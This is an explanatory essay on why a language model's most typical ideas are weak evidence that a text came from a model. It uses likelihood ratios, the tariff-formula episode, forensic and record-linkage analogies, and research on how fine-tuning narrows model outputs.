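# Why the most model-typical conclusions are the least diagnostic of model origin

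## What it means to trace an idea to a language model

Idea-level attribution means judging where an idea came from by its content, when the original wording is gone. It became a practical problem once many people began consulting chatbots before writing, speaking or making decisions. An editor or teacher may want to know whether an argument is the author's own, but often has little evidence besides the argument itself. One plausible argument is that a chatbot's most typical ideas are the hardest to trace, because people also come up with them on their own, and that only its unusual ideas reveal their source.

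### A tariff formula with two possible sources

In April 2025 the US government published the formula behind its new "reciprocal" tariffs. Axios' *How to read the White House's tariff formula* (2025) explained that, despite its Greek letters, the formula simply divides the US trade deficit with a country by US imports from that country, with a floor of 10%. Two other terms measure how strongly trade and prices respond to a tariff, but their values, 4 and 0.25, multiply to 1 and so have no effect on the result. If the US buys $100 billion of goods from a country and sells it $60 billion, the formula gives 40%.

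Axios also found that ChatGPT gave the same formula when asked how to set a tariff that brings a trade balance to zero. *Trump's tariff formula has fancy Greek symbols. No one is sure why* (Roberts, 2025) quotes the technology site The Verge, which reported that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all gave a version of it "with remarkable consistency".

The officials' accounts did not settle whether one of them had taken the tariff formula from a chatbot. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, credited government economists who had studied the subject for years. *Trump's Tariff Formula Is Still Wrong* (2025), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, collected the accounts, which had diverged within a week. The White House had attributed the formula to the Council of Economic Advisers, but the council's chairman, Stephen Miran, said it came from "someone else in the administration".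 Kevin Hassett of the National Economic Council pointed to the US Trade Representative, and the Treasury secretary denied any part in it.

Outside observers were no more certain. In *Will Malignant Stupidity Kill the World Economy?*, the economist Paul Krugman thought the formula looked like the work of a junior staffer with a couple of hours' notice, then added that AI models apparently give the same answer. In a post reproduced in Futurism's *Trump Tariffs Show Signs of Being Written by AI*, Wojtek Kopczuk, editor of the *Journal of Public Economics*, wrote "Confirmed, ChatGPT" and then "Exactly what the dumbest kid in the class would do, without edits." The second remark seems to undercut the first, because if a weak student would write the formula without help, its appearance in a government document looks like poor evidence that anyone asked a chatbot.

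### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the text before it. The same question can therefore produce different answers, all drawn from the same distribution.

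To build a chatbot, developers first train a base model on a very large body of text, with the sole task of predicting the next token. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow an exam question with an answer or with more exam questions. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on sample conversations and ratings of answers. Fine-tuning changes the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens, and nearly all users interact with the fine-tuned model.

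Temperature is a setting that adjusts the probabilities of possible continuations when the software draws one. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to one. If three continuations have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares them, giving roughly 78%, 20% and 2% after rescaling. Near zero, the software draws the most likely continuation almost every time, and temperatures above 1 make unlikely continuations more probable.

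For attribution, the probability of any one text matters less than the probability of an idea, which many different texts can express. If *q* is the question and *t* a possible answer, the model share of idea *y* is the sum

M(*y*) = Σ P(*t* | *q*), over all texts *t* that express *y*.

Researchers estimate the model share by asking a model the question many times and counting how often it answers *y*. If 80 of 100 runs of the tariff question gave the deficit divided by imports, the model share would be about 0.8. The human share, H(*y*), is the fraction of people who answer the same question with *y* without help. The Verge's test bears on the model share. Estimating how many of a hundred hurried officials would have written down the formula by themselves takes a human baseline, which is a sample of unaided people's answers.

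### Wording and idea

*IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) defines a document's ideas as what its author decided to say, including its claims, events and organisation, as opposed to the words used to express them. In its opening example, from August 2026, the commercial AI detector Pangram flagged a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated. Druckenmiller replied, "Of course I used AI." Paul Gigot, the editor of the *Journal*'s editorial pages, defended the piece by arguing that what counts is whether an op-ed reflects the author's original argument. Gigot produced no chat logs or other record of the writing, and Pangram's result, even if accurate, concerns the wording and can't establish whether the argument was Druckenmiller's own.

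*The Erosion of LLM Signatures* (Shahriar, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2025) uses a narrower definition. It treats a scientific idea as a proposed solution to a given research problem, and holds that the idea keeps its origin however heavily someone rephrases it. Tying an idea to a question is useful here because model and human shares only make sense relative to a question.

Tracing an idea also requires deciding when two texts express the same idea. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for model-written reviews of academic papers, each based on a human reviewer's text. A second model judges whether each sentence follows fully, partly or not at all from the human review, and labels the insight human, hybrid or AI accordingly. Such judgements depend on how specifically one describes the idea. Futurism reported that Grok answered the tariff question by suggesting rates adjusted "based on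 deficit size". That matches the government's plan if the idea is "higher tariffs where the deficit is larger", but the match is much less clear if the idea is one particular division. A less specific description can only raise the two shares, because more answers fall under it.

Most detectors work on wording, though people can sometimes recognize a model's wording without one. Beschizza (2026), in *Canadian politician mindlessly reads AI-generated speech, prompt and all*, described how Bill Oliver, a New Brunswick legislator, read out "Here's a more natural, flowing version of that section" while arguing that advocacy offices raise expectations beyond their powers. If Oliver had put the argument in his own words, listeners would have had only the argument to go on, and any legislator might have made it.

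Watermarks are a deliberate version of the same kind of clue. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) summarises the common design, in which the generator favours tokens on a hidden "greenlist". A secret key determines which tokens are green, and *SAMark* (2026) explains that the detector tests whether a text contains more of them than chance would predict. Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step. An ordinary text of 200 tokens will then have about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7, so a text with 140 is more than five standard deviations above the average. A person who reads the answer and later retells it chooses words without the key, so the share of green tokens falls back towards half.

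Rajendhran and colleagues tested something close to this. Seventeen computer-science graduate students and faculty wrote 50 stories, each from the outline of a story by a GPT-5.6 model, without seeing the story itself. Pangram flagged all the AI originals and 8% of the retellings. The researchers' own detector, trained on paraphrased outlines, flagged 68% of the retellings. But a story outline contains many ideas, and someone who repeats an opinion over dinner may pass on only one.

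*SemField* (2026) presents a watermark that depends on a text's meaning rather than its exact words, and tests it against software that paraphrases entire documents. A person who remembers one point from a long answer preserves much less of the meaning than that software does.

Someone asked whether an idea came from a model may honestly deny it and be wrong, because memory for the source of an idea is unreliable. *Who Asked for This?* (2026) cites a finding that people later misremember whether ideas and text came from themselves or from AI, especially when both contributed. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) describes a related risk that when tools keep offering suggestions for approval, users can come to believe a suggestion was their own idea.

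### Independent convergence

Two sources converge independently when they reach the same idea without either taking it from the other. Such matches very often have a common cause. Models learn from textbooks, newspapers and online arguments, and people learn from these too, or from other people who have read them. An idea that occurs often in this shared material is more likely both to appear in a model's answer and to occur to a person, with no contact between the two. Shahriar and colleagues start from this difficulty. They note that models learn from datasets that encode humanity's accumulated knowledge, so it is unclear whether anyone can still tell a person's new idea from a model's.

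The problem itself can also push everyone to the same place. Take someone who wants a tariff that closes a trade deficit and who assumes, for simplicity, that each percentage point of tariff cuts imports by one percent and leaves exports alone. With imports *m*, exports *x* and tariff rate *t*, imports must fall by *m* − *x*, so

*t* × *m* = *m* − *x*, and hence *t* = (*m* − *x*) / *m*.

This is the government's formula. Anyone who accepts the question and the crude assumption will arrive at it, with or without a chatbot. Why anyone accepts the assumption still needs explaining, and the reason may be that people and models share the same simple economic reasoning.

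A person and a chatbot can thus agree for several reasons. The person may have taken the idea from the chatbot, or both may have drawn on the same sources. The chatbot may also have learned the idea from the person's earlier writing, if its training data included that writing.

### The claim, step by step

The reasoning behind Kopczuk's second remark generalises. Written out as premises and conclusions, it runs:

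1. Language models favour common answers: the ideas a model gives most often are the ones most readers would expect.
2. People reach those same answers unaided.
3. So such an answer carries little information about whether it came from a model.
4. So only a model's unlikely outputs can carry information about origin.

Statements 1 and 2 are factual claims that researchers can check by counting answers. Statements 3 and 4 are inferences, and researchers need probability theory to judge whether they follow.

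An idea is *model-typical* if its model share is high, whatever its human share. It is *diagnostic* if seeing it changes the odds that it came from a model. How much the odds change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the model share divided by the human share. The claim is that the most model-typical ideas are the least diagnostic.

### Three questions about origin

"Did this come from AI?" can mean at least three different questions. Someone may want to know whether a model or an unaided person produced the idea, which model produced it, or whether it came from a particular output, such as the answer a model gave one user on a certain day.

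Evidence that helps answer one question about origin may be useless for another. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran et al., 2026) compared human and AI fiction on 10,272 writing prompts, each with one human story and one story from each of five models. Its classifiers were trained on narrative choices, such as how many subplots a story has or how often it jumps in time, with features of style removed. They scored 93.2% at distinguishing human from AI stories and 68.4% at identifying which of the six sources a story came from, where guessing would give 16.7%. (These are macro-F1 scores, which penalise both misses and false alarms and are averaged over the categories.) The most common errors were mistaking one model for another. A habit that all five models share can help distinguish them from people but not from each other. The same applies to the tariff formula, since all four chatbots gave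 versions of it.

Even when nobody disputes that a model was involved, it can be unclear whether a particular output came from it. In November 2026 the *Mail on Sunday* printed photographs of an aide to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, using ChatGPT on a train to rework a speech. According to New Vision's *UK govt says PM's speeches are mostly all his own work* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report, the aide had asked how to make the speech more "emotive". Downing Street replied that the aide had only sought feedback on a finished draft, and the Press Association reported that none of the suggestions reached the final text. Outsiders still can't be sure whether any line in the speech came from ChatGPT's answer. The best evidence would come from comparing the draft, the chat and the delivered speech.

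Tracing an idea to a particular output also establishes that a model was the source and which model it was. But a reader could be quite sure that a chatbot supplied an argument and still be unable to tell which chatbot, let alone which conversation.

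## How to weigh one idea as evidence of its source

Suppose a teacher finds an idea in an essay and wonders whether it came from a chatbot. How far the idea should shift the teacher's view depends on its likelihood ratio,

L(*y*) = M(*y*) / H(*y*).

A ratio above 1 favours a model as the source, and a ratio below 1 favours an unaided person. A ratio of 1 is no evidence either way. This use of the model share assumes that a person who consulted a chatbot passed on whatever idea it gave. The assumption is poor for someone who asks for ten suggestions and keeps the strangest one.

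### From prior odds to posterior odds

The likelihood ratio is not itself the probability that a model was the source. The teacher also needs a prior, which is the probability of a model source before taking the idea into account. The probability that a model was the source and gave idea *y* is P(model) × M(*y*), and the probability that an unaided person was the source and gave *y* is P(person) × H(*y*). Dividing one product by the other gives

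P(model | *y*) / P(person | *y*) = [P(model) / P(person)] × L(*y*).

A probability *p* equals odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

Alan Turing used this multiplier in wartime codebreaking in 1941 and called it the "factor" in favour of a hypothesis. In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good recalls telling Turing that it was essentially an application of Bayes's theorem. Good called the logarithm of the factor the weight of evidence. Turing measured it in bans, where one ban is a factor of 10, and in decibans, or tenths of a ban. Good thought a deciban, a factor of about 5/4, was roughly the smallest weight of evidence that people can perceive. A likelihood ratio of 2 is about 3 decibans, and a ratio of 100 is 20 decibans.

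Choosing the prior takes judgement. Good points out that an accused person's initial probability of guilt is much smaller if we treat them as a random person in the world than if we know they live in the village where the crime happened. A teacher might likewise give a take-home essay a much higher initial probability of being model-written than a supervised exam. But the reason for suspicion should be counted only once. Good (2003), in *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence*, warns jurors against raising the initial odds because the accused is on trial, since the trial evidence overlaps with the reasons they were charged. A teacher who became suspicious on reading an odd argument should set the prior as if they hadn't read it yet.

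### One question, four answers

Suppose each student in a class has to give one answer to the question "How could a town get more people to use its library?" The figures below are invented. They assume 5,000 answers, 1,000 from a chatbot and 4,000 from unaided students, so the prior probability that an answer came from the chatbot is 20%.

| Suggestion | Model share | Human share | Likelihood ratio | Chatbot answers | Unaided answers | Probability of a model source |
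|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open for longer | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2 | 600 | 1,200 | 33% |
| Lend tools as well as books | 0.20 | 0.002 | 100 | 200 | 8 | 96% |
| Pay people to borrow | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Provide free parking | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 10 | 800 | 1% |

Longer opening hours are the chatbot's most common suggestion, but finding them in an essay only raises the probability of a model source from 20% to 33%, because so many students suggest them too. Lending tools is also fairly typical of the chatbot, which suggests it one time in five. Hardly any students do, so finding it raises the probability from 20% to 96%. The chatbot suggests paying people to borrow only once in a thousand answers, but students suggest it just as rarely, so finding it leaves the teacher's estimate at 20%.

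So how typical an idea is of a model doesn't determine how diagnostic it is. If only 0.2% of students suggested longer opening hours, that suggestion would have a ratio of 300 and be the strongest evidence in the table. Across a whole set of ideas, the more typical ones would be less diagnostic only if human shares rose proportionally faster than model shares from the model's rare ideas to its common ones. That may happen for some questions, but the arithmetic doesn't require it.

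According to a result that Good credits to Turing, the expected factor in favour of a wrong hypothesis is 1, which limits false alarms. Good's example is a die that may be loaded to show a six one third of the time. Each six doubles the odds that it is loaded, and any other number multiplies them by 4/5. If the die is fair, the average factor is 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 4/5 = 1.

The same holds for ideas. If people at least occasionally give every idea that the model gives, the average likelihood ratio of unaided answers is

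Σ H(*y*) × M(*y*)/H(*y*) = Σ M(*y*) = 1.

High ratios must therefore be uncommon among people who had no help. If the shares are accurate, a teacher who acts only on ratios of 20 or more will wrongly suspect at most one unaided student in 20, though that can still be a lot of students. With a prior of 2%, which might suit a supervised exam, even the suggestion to lend tools would raise the probability of a model source to only 67%.

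Something like the tool-lending case seems to have occurred at Brown University in March 2026, when the economist Roberto Serrano set a take-home exam for 86 students. Gioino (2026) reports in *Humanity has chosen to become idiots* that Serrano's graders put the questions to ChatGPT and got a convoluted argument for a problem with a much simpler proof. The same argument appeared in dozens of the exams. Nobody measured what share of unaided students would have used it, but a high share is unlikely because the simpler proof was available.

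Even so, a likelihood ratio compares only two explanations, here a model and an unaided person. Students who copied from one another would also have produced matching proofs. Serrano had other grounds for suspicion, including a class average of 96 on an exam he had made harder than usual. The average had been between 65 and 80 in previous years, and it fell to 48 on the in-person final.

### What surnames have in common with ideas

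The belief that only odd outputs can reveal their source resembles a respected idea in record linkage, the task of deciding whether two records describe the same person. Fellegi and Sunter's *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969) weighs each point on which two records agree by dividing the probability of that agreement when the records belong to the same person, *m*, by its probability when they belong to different people, *u*.

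Fellegi and Sunter wrote of matching records by name that "the rarer the name the larger the weight." If a fraction *f* of the population has a given surname, and there are no spelling mistakes, two records of the same person both show that name with probability *f*, and records of two unrelated people both show it with probability *f*². Agreement on the name therefore multiplies the odds that the records belong to the same person by 1/*f*. That is 100 for a name that one person in 100 has, and 10,000 for a name that one in 10,000 has.

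The rule works in practice. *Frequency-Based Matching in Fellegi-Sunter Model of Record Linkage* (Winkler, 2000) applied it at the US Census Bureau to two Los Angeles files of 20,000 records each. When the program took account of how common each name was, it accepted 13,136 pairs as matches, up from 12,455. Most of the additional pairs had rare surnames and first names.

Rarity alone determines how much a matching surname counts as evidence, because people keep their surnames. If two records belong to one person, a rare name on the first will almost certainly be on the second. A chatbot's ideas are much less stable. If someone asks the library question again, the suggestion to pay borrowers will probably not reappear, so the hypothesis that a chatbot wrote the essay does little to explain that suggestion. Rarity *among people* still strengthens the evidence, as it does for surnames, but rarity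 in the model's own answers weakens it.

### The most that a common idea can prove

A model share can't exceed 1, because a model can't give an idea in more than all of its answers. It follows that

L(*y*) ≤ 1 / H(*y*).

An idea that a third of people reach on their own can favor a model source by at most 3 to 1, even if every chatbot gives it every time. With a prior of 20%, the probability of a model source can rise to 43% at most. The teacher can work out the 3 to 1 limit without access to any model, using a fair estimate of the share of people who reach the idea unaided.

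Likelihood ratios in forensic science often reach this ceiling. Brenner (2010), in *Fundamental problem of forensic mathematics*, considers DNA from a crime scene that matches a suspect. If the suspect left the DNA, a match is practically certain, so Brenner sets the numerator to 1, and the likelihood ratio becomes 1 divided by the probability that an unconnected person would match. The ratio for an idea is usually below its ceiling. In the example, longer opening hours have a ceiling of 3.3 but a ratio of 2, because the chatbot suggests them only 60% of the time.

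There is no matching floor, because the model share can be close to zero no matter how common an idea is among people. This is why free parking in the example counts 20 to 1 against the chatbot. An idea that is very common among people can therefore be strong evidence of a human source, but never of a model.

The ceiling also makes Kopczuk's two remarks about the tariff formula easier to reconcile. Taken literally, "the dumbest kid in the class" is one student in perhaps 30. A human share of 1/30 puts the ceiling at 30, and a model share of 0.8 would give a ratio of 24, which would raise a prior of 20% to 86%. Krugman's picture of a junior staffer with a couple of hours' notice suggests a larger human share. If half of such staffers would write down the same formula, the ratio could be at most 2 to 1.

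### Compared with whom, and on what question?

Both calculations use the same formula and differ only in the comparison group. Forensic scientists have long argued over how to choose that group. Writing on voice evidence, Hughes and Rhodes (2018) explain that the defence's account of what happened defines the group, known as the relevant population. If the defence is that some other man from the same region made a phone call, the recording has to be compared with the voices of men from that region. For an essay, the alternative to a chatbot is usually a particular author working alone, so the best comparison group is people with that author's training, reading and time.

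Often nobody knows which group a human author would come from. *What is the 'relevant population' in Bayesian forensic inference?* (2014) treats a relevant population as a probability distribution over individuals, so that a perpetrator might be male with probability 90%. The same approach works for authors. Suppose a model gives an idea in 20% of its answers, specialists reach it 20% of the time, and laypeople reach it 0.2% of the time. The likelihood ratio of model to human is 1 if the human would be a specialist and 100 if the human would be a layperson. If the two are equally likely, humans reach the idea 10.1% of the time on average, and the ratio is about 2. Even a modest chance that a human author would be a specialist removes most of the evidence for a model.

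A disciplinary case at the University of Minnesota depended partly on this point. In August 2024 Haishan Yang, a doctoral student in health economics, took an exam that allowed class materials but no AI. According to the Minnesota Daily's *Ph.D. student sues UMN, files human rights complaint after AI plagiarism expulsion*, four graders gave ChatGPT the exam questions and compared its answers with Yang's. They also pointed to an acronym in one of his essays that was not in the preparatory reading. Yang denied using AI. According to HotHardware's *Grad Student Sues School After Getting Expelled For Allegedly Using AI*, he replied that ChatGPT might have drawn on the same sources as he had, and that the acronym appears in established journals. He also alleged that the professors had altered ChatGPT's answers to resemble his.

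Putting exam questions to ChatGPT gives a rough estimate of the model share. Yang's point about sources and journals concerned the human share, which the graders' test could not measure. He already held a doctorate in economics, so classmates who had read only the set material might have been a poor comparison group for him. Laura Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, reports that besides the resemblance, the hearing panel cited irrelevant sources, missing citations and inconsistent testimony, and that the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion in February 2026.

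How strongly an answer points to a person or a model depends as much on the exact question as on which people are being compared with the models. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 language models to name one member of each of 96 categories and compared some of the results with older surveys of US undergraduates. Asked for a country, 66% of the students named the United States first, while the models named it in 2 of 820 answers. On those figures, a student is about 270 times as likely as a model to answer "the United States", so the answer is strong evidence of a person. Among students in Brazil, the share giving that answer would surely be far lower, and it would be much weaker evidence of a person.

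Wording can shift the model share too. Parikh found that "diamond" was 30% of models' answers to "Name a gemstone", but 88% when a smaller panel of models was asked for "a precious stone". Someone who took the model share from one wording and the human share from the other could be wrong by a factor of three. In real cases, the investigator seldom knows which chatbot the author used or what prompt they gave it, and has to average over the plausible possibilities.

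### Counting what people rarely say

Human answers cost more to collect than a chatbot's, and the ideas with the highest likelihood ratios are the ones hardly any person gives. Suppose a researcher asks 100 people the library question and none suggests lending tools. Putting a human share of zero into the formula would give an infinite ratio, which would mean the idea certainly came from a model.

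A medical example shows why that step is risky. *The First Positive* (2022) considers a test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If the test has produced no false positives in 13,000 trials, a doctor who takes the false-positive rate to be zero will conclude that any patient who tests positive certainly has the condition. If the rate is instead 1 in 13,000, the probability is 4.9%.

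A safer approach is to ask how large the human share could be without making the observed zero surprising. If the true share is *h*, the chance that none of *n* people gives the idea is (1 − *h*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *h* gives the upper limit that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends for side effects that no patient has yet had:

*h* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

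For 100 people the limit is just under 3%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urge surgeons to remember the approximation 3/*n* whenever they read of a complication rate of zero. If the model share is 20% and the human share could be as high as 3%, the data support a likelihood ratio of only about 7, even if the true ratio is 100. With a prior of 20%, the lower ratio gives a probability of 63% and the higher one gives 96%.

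Other methods give a best estimate instead of a cautious limit, and they disagree with each other. *A Decision-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Likelihood Ratio Methods* (Cereda, Corradi and Viscardi, 2026) compares nine methods on the equivalent problem in forensic genetics, where a DNA profile matches a suspect but is missing from the reference database. The simplest method adds the crime-scene profile to the database and counts it once. For the library question, this means treating the questioned essay as a 101st human answer, so the human share is 1/101 and the ratio is about 20. A more conservative Bayesian version of the same count halves the ratio to about 10.

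Brenner counts the profiles that occur only once in the sample. Many such profiles suggest that the population contains many rare types, which makes a chance match with any one of them less likely. If 40 of the 100 people had each made a suggestion that nobody else made, Brenner's formula would give a human share of about 0.6% and a ratio of about 34.

But Brenner's argument treats all the one-off types alike, regardless of what each idea is. That is hard to accept for an idea the researcher noticed because a model often gives it. Models and people share sources, so such an idea is probably less rare among people than a random idea missing from the sample. For accusations against individuals, the cautious ratio of 7 seems easier to defend.

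A larger sample narrows the estimate, but slowly. If the true human share of the tool-lending idea is 0.2%, a survey of 10,000 people will find about 20 who suggest it. Allowing for chance, the likelihood ratio would then lie between roughly 70 and 180.

A model's rare outputs are far harder to assess. Suppose a chatbot gives an idea once in 1,000 answers. The idea counts 100 to 1 in favour of a model only if no more than one unaided person in 100,000 would give it. To establish this by the 3/*n* rule, a researcher would have to question about 300,000 people and find that none of them gave the idea.

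## Why trained models favour common answers

Human shares are expensive to measure, but the way developers train chatbots gives some idea in advance of how a model's answers are likely to differ from people's. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning on sample questions and answers. They then use preference training, in which raters score or compare several answers to the same question and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind raters prefer.

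Some researchers think a model's answers are so alike because of the raters. Others think the base model already leans towards certain answers and fine-tuning mostly brings this out.

### Raters like familiar text

Someone who asks a chatbot five times for a joke about coffee may get the same joke each time. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trace this sameness to the people whose ratings are used to train the model. They cite psychological research showing that people tend to like what is familiar and to judge easily processed text as truer and better. A rater with these tendencies will score a conventional answer above an unusual one that is just as good, which the researchers call typicality bias.

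They model it by splitting the reward for an answer *t* into two parts:

r(*t*) = u(*t*) + α log B(*t*).

Here u(*t*) is the answer's true usefulness and B(*t*) is the probability that the base model gives it. B(*t*) stands in for familiarity because the base model learned it from an enormous amount of text. The weight α is how much familiarity counts. If α is zero, raters care only about usefulness.

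*Verbalized Sampling* tests whether α is above zero using HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, the response to which a base model assigned higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness score. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. A response one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair had roughly a 59% chance of being rated more helpful. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness lowered the estimates to 0.46 and 0.49.

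Two equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clearly written answer may be both easier to predict and more helpful, and this test would count some of that clarity as typicality.

### From the raters' taste to a sharper model

Preference training doesn't simply maximise the reward, because a model trained that way can drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, here taken to be the base model. If π(*t*) is the trained model's probability of giving answer *t*, training tries to maximise

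Σ π(*t*) r(*t*) − β Σ π(*t*) log[π(*t*)/B(*t*)].

The sum on the left is the average reward. The sum on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the trained model matches the base model and grows as the two differ more. The coefficient β sets the weight of this divergence, so a larger β keeps the trained model closer to the base model.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof of the solution. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total, so a small increase in π(*t*) must be worth the same for every answer. That worth is r(*t*) − β log[π(*t*)/B(*t*)] − β. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π(*t*) gives

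π(*t*) ∝ B(*t*) × exp(r(*t*)/β),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Typicality bias enters through the reward. Substituting the two-part formula for r(*t*) turns the term α log B(*t*) into another power of B(*t*), so that

π(*t*) ∝ B(*t*)^γ × exp(u(*t*)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

The last factor is the same for equally useful answers, so only B(*t*)^γ affects their relative probabilities. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which sharpens the distribution. If α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, γ is 3, and an answer that was twice as probable as another in the base model becomes eight times as probable. If developers halve β, γ rises to 5 and the answer becomes 32 times as probable.

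This is the same as lowering the temperature to 1/γ, so an exponent of 2 has the same effect as a temperature of 0.5.

Sharpening matters most when the possible answers are about equally useful, as with jokes, opinions and most requests for suggestions. When they differ in usefulness, that difference can easily outweigh familiarity. If β is 0.1, an extra 0.5 reward for true usefulness multiplies an answer's weight by e⁵, or about 148, which can make a correct but unfamiliar answer more likely than a familiar wrong one.

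The HelpSteer estimates can't go directly into the formula for γ, because they measure the effect of the *average* log-probability per token, whereas α multiplies the log-probability of the whole answer. For 200-token answers, an effect of 0.57 per unit of the average is only about 0.003 per unit of the total. With β at 0.1, that gives a γ of about 1.03, compared with 6.7 for one-token answers. Even a γ of 1.03 can noticeably change which long texts a model produces, because their probabilities differ so much. But the test is much better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

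### Convergence before anyone rates an answer

Fine-tuning as a whole narrows what models produce. Zhang and colleagues scored how much the outputs of Tülu 3, an openly documented 70-billion-parameter model, differed in meaning. The score fell from 22.5% in the base model to 5.3% after supervised and preference training. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) reports a similar contrast on opinion questions, where the average vocabulary overlap between two answers from the same model was 0.076 for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 0.368 for the fine-tuned version.

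Typicality bias can't explain all of this, because much of it happens before raters have any influence. For *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) collected 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended requests from four models at successive stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the average similarity between a model's responses was already between 0.71 and 0.81, where 1 means identical content. By the end of training it had risen only to between 0.81 and 0.84. The requests that drew the most uniform answers early in training nearly always did so later too.

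The researchers fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model themselves to see whether supervised fine-tuning creates this convergence or only exposes it. They used 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors, which avoided the five test topics and the vehicles (the things a topic is compared to) that they expected the model to produce. The model still settled on a river for time, a photograph for nostalgia, a shadow for doubt and a map for language. Its answers for hope were more varied.

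They then added a single metaphor for each topic to the training data and repeated the experiment. When the added metaphor used the vehicle that the model already favoured, that vehicle's average share rose from 39% to 69%. When it used the model's sixth most common vehicle, that vehicle's share stayed between 1% and 12%. A single food comparison, which the model had never produced, had no effect. After training on a metaphor that likened time to a sandwich, the model still wrote about rivers 48% of the time and never about sandwiches. It adopted the sandwich metaphor only when the training data contained five to seven copies of it.

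Models may favour common answers even without fine-tuning. When Fortier and colleagues asked the Llama base model to complete "Here is a metaphor about time", it compared time to things ranging from rubber bands to worms. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, as a chatbot might, 87% of the metaphors compared time to a river. Two other base models compared it to a thief instead, in 85% and 76% of their metaphors.

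This is good evidence that the base model limits which answers can become dominant. But the experiment covered only five topics and used about a thousand training examples, while developers use millions. At that larger scale, the choice of data matters. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 that share a base model. One version, trained on the written reasoning of two other AI models, lost 62% of the base model's diversity of meaning in supervised fine-tuning and 4% more in preference training. Another, trained on a broader mix of sources, lost 38% and then 23%. Versions that skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding kept 93% on average.

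Those figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that supervised fine-tuning only reveals what was already in the model. They also suggest that raters' tastes can enter early, since some of the sample answers came from chatbots such as GPT-4, which had already been through preference training.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), Jang, Kim and Lee compared training stages using a simpler task. They told models to pick among options with stated probabilities, such as 70% and 30%, and measured how far the results strayed from those probabilities, on a scale from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. For the open model OLMo 2, the distance was 0.24 in the base model, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after a final round of reinforcement learning. It also grew in Mistral 7B, from 0.20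 to 0.45, although the public description of that model's fine-tuning mentions no preference training.

Neither account explains everything. The base model seems to determine which answers can become favourites, which explains why a chatbot compares time to a river rather than to some arbitrary object. Supervised fine-tuning can then make one of those answers dominant without any ratings. Typicality bias could explain why preference training narrows the answers further and tends to favour familiar ones.

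### What sharpening alone would do to the evidence

None of these papers works out what sharpening does to a likelihood ratio. The derivation that follows is not taken from them, though it uses the formula for γ. It starts from the simplest possible case, in which the base model gives each idea exactly as often as unaided people do, all the ideas are equally useful, and fine-tuning raises every share to the power γ. Then

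M(*y*) = H(*y*)^γ / *Z*,

where *Z* is the sum of H^γ over all the ideas and makes the model shares add up to 1. Dividing by the human share gives

L(*y*) = H(*y*)^(γ − 1) / *Z*.

If γ is greater than 1, L(*y*) rises with H(*y*). The idea most common among people is then also the strongest evidence of model origin.

Suppose people give only four answers to the question "How could a household waste less food?" The invented shares below give these results when γ = 3 and the prior probability of a model source is 20%.

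| Idea | Human share | Human share cubed | Model share | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a model source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan meals | 0.4 | 0.064 | 0.64 | 1.6 | 29% |
| Freeze leftovers | 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.27 | 0.9 | 18% |
| Buy smaller amounts | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.08 | 0.4 | 9% |
| Share with neighbours | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 2% |

Planning meals is the model's most typical idea, but it is only weak evidence of model origin. Sharpening can raise the ratio to at most 1/0.4, or 2.5, which would bring the probability of model origin to 38%.

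The rare idea is much more diagnostic, but it points to a person, whereas the original claim suggests it would point to a model. An unaided person is ten times as likely as the model to propose sharing food with the neighbours, so the proposal lowers the probability of a model source from 20% to about 2%. If sharpening were the only difference between models and people, odd ideas would be signs of a human author rather than a chatbot.

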